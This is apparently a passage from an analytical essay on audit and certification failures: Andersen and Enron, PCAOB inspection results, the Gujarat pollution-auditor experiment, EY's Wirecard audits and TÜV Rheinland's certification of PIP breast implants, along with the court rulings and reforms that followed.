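Andersen's document policy required auditors to keep only the papers needed to support their final opinion and to destroy drafts and notes when an audit ended. The Enron team had mostly ignored the policy. On 10 October 2001 a partner, Michael Odom, urged staff to follow it. He said that if they destroyed something in the normal course and a lawsuit arrived the next day, "that's great". Two days later Nancy Temple, one of the firm's lawyers, suggested reminding the team again, although the policy prohibited destroying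 related documents once litigation was threatened.

On 19 October, Andersen received a copy of the SEC's request to Enron for information. On 23 October, Duncan called an urgent meeting and told the whole team to comply with the policy. Staff shredded documents in the office, sent more away for bulk shredding, and deleted tens of thousands of emails and other files. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

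In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of corruptly persuading its employees to destroy documents. The jurors had said they were deadlocked after seven days and took three more to reach a verdict. The court sentenced the firm to five years' probation and a $500,000 fine. *Significant Meaninglessness*, a commentary published by the Cato Institute, suggests that the verdict rested on a lawyer's advice to alter a memo rather than on the shredding.

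The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction on 31 May 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005), the justices found that the trial judge's instructions let jurors convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful, and did not require them to connect the document destruction to any particular proceeding. The New York Times reported that the ruling left open whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent.

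By then it hardly mattered to the firm. Enron had fired Andersen in January 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White-Collar Prosecutions May Face Higher Hurdle*, and other clients left after the indictment that March. Andersen, which had 28,000 American employees, shrank to a very small staff.

The charge against Andersen was about documents, so neither the verdict nor its reversal decided whether its audits were any good. But the document policy is a warning to any court that receives a certificate. An auditor who keeps everything that supports the opinion and throws away the drafts and notes removes the doubts from the file, even if nobody meant to hide anything. Duncan's surviving note about pushing limits is more useful evidence about Enron's accounts than the opinion Andersen signed.

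### Complicity and bias

An auditor can approve misleading accounts in good faith, so Andersen's approval of Enron's accounts does not prove that its partners knew they were misleading and signed for the money. In a 1997 article and in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman and colleagues suggest that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. This summary of the two articles comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

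Parts of Andersen's conduct fit each explanation. The February 2001 meeting looks like bias, since 14 experienced people went through the warning signs and reassured themselves that they could manage them. The Raptors are harder to explain as bias, because bias needs room for interpretation and Andersen's experts had said there was none. The removal of the accountant and the shredding were certainly conscious decisions, although the people who made them may have thought they were justified.

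Whether an auditor is dishonest or biased affects which remedies are likely to work. The threat of punishment or damages should deter an auditor who knows an opinion is false, but it will do less to deter one who believes it. At trial, a lawyer may be able to catch a dishonest auditor in a lie, whereas a biased one will testify sincerely and probably persuasively that the company's procedures were adequate.

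### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The Act bars accounting firms from selling internal auditing or most kinds of consulting to companies whose accounts they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. An audit committee of independent directors, rather than the company's executives, appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that registers, inspects and can fine the auditors of listed companies.

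Companies still pay their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms regularly, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not adopt the idea. An audit committee is at best a partial substitute. Enron had one, and its written duties included ensuring the auditor's independence. Its members heard in 1999 that the company's accounting was "at the edge" of acceptable practice, but none asked for a second opinion.

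The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and the rest at least once every three years. Its most widely quoted figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. For the Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers), the rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It rose to 26% in 2022, stayed there in 2023 and fell to 20% in 2024.

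The 2025 results, published in August 2026, were much better. The Big Four's combined rate fell to 8%, as Flook (2026) reports in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Deloitte and Ernst & Young were at 5%, PricewaterhouseCoopers at 9% and KPMG at 13%. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were at 34% and 33%. The PCAOB reported a rate of 39% across all the firms it inspected in 2024, down from 46% the year before.

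An audit can be deficient even if the accounts are right. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), inspectors found that KPMG had not done enough work to support its opinion in 8 of 64 audits, but they did not classify any of the opinions as incorrect. Inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts are wrong, because they see the auditor's file and the company's public statements but have no direct access to the company's books or managers. For the same reason, an audit that passes inspection may still have missed a fraud, since the file may look complete if the client lied convincingly.

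The 13% rate is also not an estimate for all of KPMG's audits. Inspectors chose 48 of the 64 because they seemed risky in some way, and all eight deficient audits were among those 48, which suggests the rate among ordinary audits is lower. But in 2023 inspectors found deficiencies in about a quarter of each group, 11 of 43 risk-based selections and 4 of the other 15. The numbers are too small to settle whether the rates differ. Inspectors also look at only part of each audit, and the PCAOB warns that results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the accounting profession's Center for Audit Quality, also describes the results as less than a comprehensive assessment of a firm, while welcoming the lower rates as a sign of progress.

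The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the sharp fall in 2025 at about 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the trend since 2022 would have produced a rate of 17%. The article suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private before publication. The Big Four's reports all carried the same date the previous year, but this time the dates were spread over nine weeks, which might mean that some firms had won changes. The article describes this as speculation.

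Better audits and softer inspections would both lower the rate, and the published figures do not distinguish between them. The figures are also poor evidence of Sarbanes-Oxley's effect. The PCAOB did not exist before the Act, so nobody has comparable figures from Andersen's time. The Act's main rules on independence also stayed the same while the Big Four's rate more than doubled and then fell by two-thirds, so something else must have caused these changes.

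### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

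The rules looked strict, but many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements because audit fees were too low. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for false reporting. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, a kind of rotation that Congress had declined to impose. But plants in the comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

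The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
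- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These unannounced "back-checks" measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000, with 40,000 for those in between.

Near the end, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. They then had two readings of the same pollution under each system.

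Under the old system, the auditors were plainly making up numbers. For particulate matter (soot and dust), they reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checkers found 59% of plants over the limit. On those figures, at least 52 of every 93 reports of compliance were false. Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings were within the limits, and the auditors' share was 29 percentage points higher.

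The new system cut that gap by about 80%, to roughly 5 points, but it did not end false reporting. Suspiciously many particulate matter readings were still just under the limit. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported a plant within the limits 18 percentage points less often when the researchers had assigned them to it, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

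Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, average pollution in the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the others. Capping the few most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

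The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over smaller violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Accurate audits changed what a plant did when the results were likely to lead to a penalty.

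### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot fully show which change mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them at once. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If auditors got higher pay but nobody checked their work, they could take the money without doing better audits. If back-checks were the only change, plants would still hire their own auditors, so an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

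The evidence on the accuracy bonus is weaker. When the bonus began in the second year, auditors' reported pollution levels jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. But it started everywhere in the new system at the same time, so the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed then. Back-checks also seemed to matter by themselves, since auditors in the old system reported more accurately if one of their plants had recently had a back-check, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

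The experiment shows that auditors who were misreporting could report truthfully when they had an incentive to, as one would expect if they had been lying deliberately. An auditor who invents a soot reading knows he is not just interpreting the evidence generously. Pollution readings are not a good way to test whether better incentives would also correct the judgement of an honest auditor who has grown too close to a client, so the experiment does not refute Bazerman and colleagues.

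### From emissions to procedures

The Gujarat reform depended on measurement. A second team could sample the same outlet a few days later, and a large gap between the two readings was good evidence that the first was wrong. Some questions about a company's procedures can be checked the same way. For example, two competent auditors who pulled Airbus's Ghana file should both have found the outside report on the first agent.

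Two auditors might disagree about whether it was reasonable to approve the agent, or whether a company that approves it needs a stronger compliance team. Neither can point to a measurement that proves the other wrong. If auditors' pay depended on matching a second auditor's opinion, they would learn to predict that opinion, and both might settle on a conventional checklist. Audits would then be more consistent but no more likely to catch inadequate procedures.

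Random assignment and central payment do not need an objective measurement, so they should be easier to apply elsewhere, including in proposals for someone other than the developer to choose AI auditors. But the Gujarat experiment never tested them without back-checks. Credit ratings, which rely much more on judgement, provide some supporting evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. This was not an experiment, and companies that bring in a lot of business may differ in other ways, but it suggests that fees can affect judgements as well as lead auditors to invent numbers.

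An auditor can measure a plant's waste water in a day, but may need months to understand the accounts of a company as complicated as Enron. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year. That would avoid paying a new firm to learn the business every year, but would also give the auditor more time to adopt the client's point of view.

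## Wirecard: clean opinions on cash that did not exist

Wirecard, a German company that processed card payments for merchants, reported cash that nobody could find, whereas Enron had misdescribed deals that had mostly happened. Wirecard was one of Germany's most admired technology companies, worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. EY (Ernst & Young) had audited it for about a decade and given its accounts clean opinions. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the next set because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion in trustee accounts existed, and the company collapsed within days. The Irish Times' *Wirecard shares slump on missing €1.9 billion* puts the sum at about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet.

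Accountants can't disagree in good faith about whether a bank holds €1.9 billion, as they can about the value of an energy contract. "Cash is easy to audit," said the head of audit at a rival firm, quoted in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. EY's mistake was in what evidence it accepted and from whom.

### Why the money was in trustee accounts

Wirecard said that in countries where it had no licence, mainly in Asia, it passed merchants on to partner firms, which supposedly processed the payments and owed Wirecard a commission. In 2014 this business accounted for half of the group's revenue and three-quarters of its operating profit before depreciation, according to Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021). It is usually called the Wambach report after Martin Wambach, the accountant whose team a German parliamentary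 committee appointed to examine EY's files.

Very little of the commission reached Wirecard. Most of it supposedly went to a trustee, as security for the partners in case a merchant went bust and left them to cover refunds. The more business the partners did, the more security they needed, so Wirecard had to fund its growth with borrowing and new capital.

Wambach's team could not see why the partners needed so much protection. They could claim against the merchant first, and could normally hold back part of its takings. They did not have to pay Wirecard's commission for six to nine months, and some already held cash deposits from Wirecard. According to EY's files, no partner defaulted on its debts to Wirecard between 2011 and 2018. In its risk report for early 2014, Wirecard put the expected loss on those debts at €41,500. An auditor who had pressed the question of why the partners needed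 this money as protection might have begun to doubt that it existed.

### Bank confirmations and trustee letters

To check a cash balance, an auditor normally writes to the bank to request a bank confirmation. With the client's permission, the bank replies directly to the auditor, stating the balance on a given date. Because the client never handles the reply, it would need help from inside the bank to fake one, or would have to trick the auditor into writing to the wrong address. A bank statement or screenshot supplied by the client lacks this protection.

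With a trustee account, the bank's customer is the trustee, who stands between the company and the bank. A letter from the trustee is outside evidence of a kind, but it establishes only what the trustee is willing to write, so the auditor still needs confirmation from the bank.

Wirecard's trustee accounts were supposedly at OCBC, a large bank in Singapore. From 2016 to 2018, EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee instead of checking with OCBC directly, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in City AM's *EY ‘failed to request Wirecard bank statements for three years’*. OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee had ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020).

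EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws, which might explain why OCBC would not answer without its customer's consent. But a trustee who really held the money could presumably have given that consent, and a refusal to give it would have been a warning.

In March 2016, EY had a particular reason to ask about the cash. Shan Rajaratnam, a director of the trustee company Citadelle, had made a statement that nearly revealed the truth, apparently because people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate. Wirecard's managers scrambled to explain it, and Rajaratnam then confirmed to EY that he did hold the cash. This account, from The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), draws on documents and testimony from the chief witness in the later criminal trial. EY declined to comment.

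The evidence for what the partners owed was no better. For the 2014 accounts, three of them confirmed debts totalling €128.4 million, and their figures matched Wirecard's books exactly. For other debts worth €11.3 million, EY obtained outside confirmation of only 10% and relied on internal notes from Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer, for the rest.

### The warnings EY had

EY suspected that something might be wrong. In March 2015 it asked its forensic specialists, whom auditors do not usually involve in routine audits, to look into some of the partners. One was PayEasy, in the Philippines, which accounted for about 18% of what customers and partners owed the group.

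PayEasy's website did not work, and its telephone number was always busy. An EY employee in the Philippines visited the address Wirecard had supplied and learned that PayEasy had moved out, but the building's managers did not know when or where to. The companies regulator still listed PayEasy but could not say whether it was active, and the latest document on file dated from 2011.

On the day the employee reported the last of these findings, EY received an email that seemed to explain them. The sender, who signed as PayEasy's financial controller, blamed gaps in the regulator's online records. The email had gone first to Marsalek, who forwarded it to the chief financial officer, Burkhard Ley, who forwarded it to EY. Wambach's team found no sign that EY had verified it. EY had also noticed that a €23 million payment credited to PayEasy came from a different company, and wrote in the file that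 the payer was unknown. The forensic check still ended with no objections.

The next warning came from EY's own staff. In 2016 a partner at EY India, supported by a second partner as a witness, reported a conversation with the finance chief of Hermes, an Indian group that Wirecard had just bought. Senior Wirecard managers allegedly had a stake in the fund that had sold Hermes. The fund would receive up to €110 million more if Hermes met its targets, and staff were allegedly inventing revenue to meet them. The finance chief had also asked what "personal compensation" the EY partner would expect for accepting the figures.

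EY took this to Wirecard's boards, and the management board then hired EY's forensic team to investigate, under the name Project Ring. The investigation went badly:

- On 8 September 2016 Ley offered to disclose his personal finances. Four days later he withdrew the offer.
- On 16 March 2017 EY told Ley that it still lacked adequate evidence for some of the revenue booked in 2015 and 2016.
- On 29 March EY warned the supervisory board that it would qualify its opinion unless it soon received evidence on more than 20 open questions.
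- On 4 April the forensic team reported signs that someone had deliberately inflated Hermes's profit. It marked the other three allegations "pending", because it had not yet interviewed anyone or reviewed any emails.
- On 5 April EY gave the group accounts a clean opinion.

In that last week, EY mainly collected assurances from the managers. They denied in writing that they had a stake in the fund. One of the signers was the head of accounting, whom the whistleblower had accused of directing the false revenue. The managers suggested that the affair came from a personal quarrel in India. EY's own audit plan ranked statements by management below outside evidence and required staff to corroborate them.

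The Financial Times had also been questioning Wirecard's accounts since April 2015, and in October 2018 a member of Wirecard's legal team in Singapore sent the newspaper thousands of internal emails, according to Ciferi, an audit blog. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, responded by investigating the newspaper for market manipulation. The investigation may have reassured people who wanted to believe Wirecard, but BaFin had not checked the cash. In April 2017 EY had reviewed the Indian allegations and critical reports by short-sellers and a German magazine, and left its risk rating for Wirecard at "moderate".

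EY also gave clean opinions for the next two years. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* describes an addendum in which Wambach later examined the 2018 audit. He argued that Wirecard's data were not detailed enough for EY to check individual transactions, and that EY seemed to have verified the partner revenue only indirectly, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee.

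### What KPMG asked for

In late 2019 Wirecard hired KPMG to conduct a special forensic audit. KPMG wanted original bank records, proof that the trustee had received the money, and interviews with key employees. According to the NZ Herald, it did not receive bank statements for about €1 billion supposedly paid to the first trustee. Original documents were missing, other material came late, and interviews were hard to arrange. KPMG also said it could not conclusively assess whether the bank confirmations sent to EY were reliable.

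In its April 2020 report, KPMG said it had been unable to verify the money, but it did not accuse anyone of inventing it. Such a finding gives a company that bears the burden of proof nothing to show a court. EY had looked at similarly thin evidence for years and given clean opinions that looked like proof.

By then the cash had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, and EY had seen account statements. In June 2020 the banks told EY that the paperwork was spurious and the accounts did not exist. They also said the money had never entered the country, PYMNTS reported. Wirecard announced on 18 June that EY had found "spurious balance confirmations", and its shares fell by two-thirds within half an hour, according to DW's *Wirecard shares plunge as €1.9 billion goes missing* (2020). Days later Wirecard admitted that the money probably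 did not exist.

EY therefore helped expose the fraud, using information from the banks themselves. If EY had asked the banks earlier, the fraudsters might have forged a reply, but that would have been much harder than producing a screenshot.

### Was finding the fraud part of EY's job?

EY says it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EY’s Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator*. Auditors in this position usually add that a statutory audit, the yearly audit the law requires, offers only reasonable assurance and is not a criminal investigation.

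Rödl & Partner accept much of this. Auditors have limited time and staff, so they concentrate on the riskiest areas rather than check everything. German auditing standards let them assume that a client's documents are genuine unless something suggests otherwise. Fraud is hardest to find when it involves the senior managers who are supposed to run the controls.

But the same standards require an auditor to plan the work so that a conscientious professional would detect fraud that materially affects the accounts. Once there are signs that documents may be false, the auditor can no longer presume they are genuine. EY had such signs by March 2015. Its files for 2015 and 2016 contain no analysis of the standard list of fraud indicators and no record of the risk that senior managers would override the controls, which auditors must assume exists. At Wirecard, those managers personally supplied the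 evidence, often just before EY was due to sign.

Whether a company has the cash on its balance sheet is close to the centre of what the auditor agrees to examine, so the argument about scope is also weaker than it would be if the fraud had been outside the accounts.

Wambach's team had only a month and worked mostly on EY's laptops in EY's Berlin office. They treated anything missing from the files as work that EY had not done. They acknowledged the risk of hindsight bias and did not judge any audit as a whole.

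After investigating for several years, the German audit regulator, Apas, found "grave" and "repeated" breaches of professional duty, according to PYMNTS. It considered the audits grossly negligent but did not find that EY had acted with criminal intent, although it had earlier told prosecutors that EY might have committed a crime. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that EY audited properly and was simply outwitted.

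### What it cost EY

In 2023 Apas fined EY €500,000 and banned it from taking on new listed audit clients in Germany for two years. EY appealed, then dropped the appeal in March 2024, saying it disagreed with some of the findings but wanted to end the proceedings. The Irish Times' *German watchdog finds EY’s Wirecard audits grossly negligent* (2024) reports that EY had also lost significant market share among Germany's largest companies. The lost clients probably cost a firm of EY's size much more than the fine did.

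One person familiar with discussions at EY told the newspaper that the firm was "rather pleased" with the regulator's ruling, because German law capped EY's damages at €4 million unless it had acted with intent. The finding of gross negligence therefore hurt EY's reputation but left the cap in place.

In 2021, the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act raised Germany's liability cap for audits of listed companies to €16 million and removed it for grossly negligent auditors. The change came too late to cover the Wirecard audits. Had it applied, a court that agreed with Apas could have made EY pay for the entire loss it caused.

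Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, has sued EY in Stuttgart for about €1.5 billion, which he can recover only if the old liability cap does not apply. Investors, by contrast, generally have to prove something close to intentional harm, because the auditor's statutory duty under the German Commercial Code is to the company. Many investors hoped to settle their common questions in a model case before the Bavarian Supreme Court. In February 2025 that court ruled, subject to appeal, that the questions about EY's audits did not belong in the model procedure.

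Shareholders have little chance of recovering their money from Wirecard itself. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that their damages claims rank behind those of ordinary creditors. A year later, MOZ's *Wirecard-Prozess in München* reported that some 50,000 shareholders would probably get nothing.

### The criminal trial

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 with the former head of accounting and Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran the business in Dubai. Bellenhaus has largely confirmed the charges, and the other two deny them. Marsalek disappeared in 2020.

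Braun maintains that the partner business was real and that Marsalek's group stole the proceeds without his knowledge. In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called this speculation and said the court had found no sign that the partner business existed, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. Prosecutors were due to make their closing speech on 10 December 2026. The court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, though the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard* says the verdict could come later.

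If the judges are right about the partners, EY spent years collecting confirmations of debts from a business that did not exist.

### Citing an opinion based on false evidence

If Wirecard had faced a failure-to-prevent charge in 2019 and relied on its clean opinions, they would have looked impressive. EY, a leading firm, had given them year after year, and ten experienced accountants had prepared or approved all or part of its March 2016 memo on how to account for the partner business. But the memo's main conclusion rested largely on what Wirecard's managers had told EY, so the involvement of ten accountants did not provide ten independent reasons to believe the managers.

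Auditors can also base an approval on earlier ones. Hermes had included interest and tax items in its "earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation", which increased the payment to its seller by an estimated €13.6 million. EY accepted this partly because an outside adviser had not objected, and partly because Hermes's audited accounts already treated the items that way. Some of the internal notes that EY accepted as evidence that debtors could pay had been in use since 2014.

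A court could ask how each important piece of evidence reached the auditor. If it came directly from an independent bank, it adds something to the company's own word. If it passed through the company's managers, as the PayEasy email did, the court should treat it as a statement by the company, even when an auditor has based an opinion on it. The court would need the auditor's working papers to trace the evidence, because the opinion does not list it.

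A company whose board was deceived along with the auditor, as Braun says happened at Wirecard, is a harder case. Such a board is less to blame than one that took part in the fraud, and a judge might impose a lighter sentence. But the certificate would be no better as evidence, because the auditor's conclusion would still depend on a lie, whoever told it. The company would have to prove its defence some other way, for example by showing that it had required direct bank confirmations and that someone had gone to unusual lengths to fake them.

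If senior managers supplied the false evidence, it should count against the company, because managers who deceive an auditor are unlikely to run honest controls elsewhere. Delayed or missing evidence may also be informative. EY waited more than six months for usable data on Hermes, and its forensic team closed Project Ring in 2018 without holding some of the agreed interviews. A company that wants credit for a clean opinion should therefore have to disclose what the auditor asked for and did not get.

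## PIP breast implants: a certified quality system and an unsafe product

From 2002 until 2010, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a manufacturer in the south of France, filled many of its breast implants with a cheap industrial silicone that was not approved for use in the human body. Throughout that time, PIP held a certificate for its quality system from TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing group that acted as its notified body. Like EY at Wirecard, TÜV Rheinland relied on records that the client's managers had prepared for it. French judges later found that asking an outside supplier one question would have confirmed that something was wrong.

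Perhaps 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, according to a lawyer for the victims quoted in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. The reinsurer Gen Re also counts more than 400,000 potential claimants. About 5,000 of the women were in Germany, according to the broadcaster BRF. The implants were liable to rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution.

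### What TÜV Rheinland examined

PIP needed two approvals from its notified body, TÜV Rheinland. The first covered its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. TÜV Rheinland gave this approval in October 1997 and renewed it in 2002, 2004 and 2007, according to a 2023 ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*).

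The second certificate covered the implant's design. It became necessary when the EU moved breast implants into class III, the category for the riskiest medical devices. PIP submitted its design file on 25 February 2004 and received the certificate 19 days later. The file named a medical-grade gel from an American supplier, Nusil. According to the criminal investigation, PIP had by then been using a different gel for well over a year.

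The design certificate may have been a sound judgement of the design file, which specified Nusil gel. To check whether the implants leaving the factory matched that design, someone would have had to open a few and analyse their contents, and TÜV Rheinland never ordered such a test.

The audits of the quality system did not fill that gap, because the auditors relied on documents, staff interviews and the records of sample batches. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says the regulations required it to verify the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products".

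That fairly describes the rules at the time, but few patients would have guessed it from the CE mark. Gen Re remarks that people associate the mark with a thoroughly tested product, though many of the devices that carry it have never been tested.

### How PIP hid the gel

TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), in its judgment *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), lists eight visits before December 2008: one in 1998, two in 2000, two in 2001, and one each in November 2003, November 2004 and March 2006. Only the last three took place after the fraud began. The list may be incomplete, since French judges mention another audit in July 2002. TÜV Rheinland itself counts 13 audits over its whole relationship with PIP, or one every 11.5 months on average.

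Before each visit, PIP switched its production line back to the approved gel. Staff hid the containers of industrial silicone, and managers gave the auditors documents that mentioned only Nusil. PIP also deleted the unapproved gel from its computerised purchasing records.

PIP did not invent purchases of the approved gel, which came from Nusil. Its genuine records showed that orders from Nusil fell sharply from 2002 and that there were none in 2004, although PIP made about 20,000 silicone implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. TÜV Rheinland's auditors were on site from 24 to 26 November 2004.

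The French medical products regulator, AFSSAPS, inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that many implants contained the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, and TÜV Rheinland suspended the company's certificates. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence in December 2013, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

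The victims could recover little from PIP. Its insurance cover was capped at €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to the French legal study *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. Many victims therefore sued the certifier.

### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants on 1 December 2008 and had them removed in 2012 on medical advice. She sued TÜV Rheinland for at least €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Two lower courts rejected her claim. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the medical devices directive required of a notified body.

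The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, although the directive allowed it to do so. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate could remain in force.

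The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who receive the device. Whether they can claim damages from a careless notified body depends on national law, but the national rules must be no harsher than those for similar domestic claims and must not make it practically impossible to succeed. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the English barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) describe the court as firmly returning the question of liability to the national courts.

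The ruling gave certifiers an incentive to examine only what they must, because a certifier that examines less will find less evidence of fraud and so will have to investigate further less often. The duty to investigate therefore depends on what counts as evidence and whether the certifier has to look for it. German and French judges answered those questions differently.

### Germany: no breach, then a possible claim

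Schmitt lost her final appeal at the Bundesgerichtshof in June 2017. The court held that TÜV Rheinland had not broken any duty, because it had made its regular visits and had no reason for suspicion before December 2008. Her lawyers argued that silicone implants were themselves grounds for suspicion, because they were dangerous and a manufacturer could easily swap the gel unnoticed. The judges replied that this was only an abstract risk. On the EU court's reading, even a product in the highest risk class requires special checks only if there is some sign of trouble.

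They also discounted two official documents that a newspaper had mentioned. One was a 2001 American warning about PIP's saline implants. TÜV Rheinland learned of this warning only in 2011. The other was a British report about soya oil as a filling.

The judgment is limited evidence of TÜV Rheinland's diligence, because an appeal of this kind is about law and the judges had to accept the facts as the lower court had found them. Schmitt had filed a French regulatory report on the scandal but had not explained its contents, and her lawyers relied on it too late for the court to consider it. Both sides agreed that TÜV Rheinland had not regularly inspected PIP's business records. Since the judges saw no duty to inspect them, they did not have to consider what the purchasing records for 2004 would have shown.

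In February 2020 the same court was more receptive to a health insurer, which wanted €50,287.15 for further operations on 26 women. The judges ruled out a claim based on TÜV Rheinland's contract with PIP, because the contract existed to get PIP's implants onto the market and nothing suggested that the women had chosen their implants because of the certifier's work (Bundesgerichtshof, *Haftung der vom Hersteller fehlerhafter Silikonbrustimplantate beauftragten Benannten Stelle gegenüber Patientinnen*, 2020). But the judges said that the law on medical devices was meant to protect patients, and that a notified body that carelessly broke it could owe them damages.

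The court reasoned in part that a notified body has a financial reason to be lax if the manufacturer can sue it for breach of contract when it is too strict, but nobody can sue it when it is too lax. The court sent the case back to Nuremberg to establish whether TÜV Rheinland had broken its duties, and no final result is known. Under German law, a certifier can thus be liable to patients, but the country's highest civil court has not found TÜV Rheinland liable.

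### France: the records were the warning

French courts disagreed for a decade over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon found that it was, and ordered it to pay provisional compensation of €3,400 each to some 1,700 women, about €5.8 million in all, while it appealed. Two years later the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence decided that TÜV Rheinland had done nothing wrong, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* (2015). The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in October 2018 and sent the case to Paris.

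In 2021, three appeal courts reached different results for different groups of claimants. The Versailles court rejected the claims of more than 200 women living in Sweden. The Aix-en-Provence court, hearing a separate case, this time found TÜV Rheinland liable. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) described this as the first such finding by an appeal court. It awarded €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The Paris court also found TÜV Rheinland liable, but only from 1 September 2006.

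The Cour de cassation ruled on all of these in May 2023. It accepted the Schmitt test, under which TÜV Rheinland needed to act only if it had evidence of a problem, but agreed with the judges in Aix that the purchasing records contained such evidence. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department on their visits from November 2004 onwards, and some of them told criminal investigators that the supply of raw materials was one of the first things an audit covered. A year with 20,000 implants and no purchases of approved gel was an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit.

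The judges reasoned that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. TÜV Rheinland could also have asked Nusil how much it had delivered.

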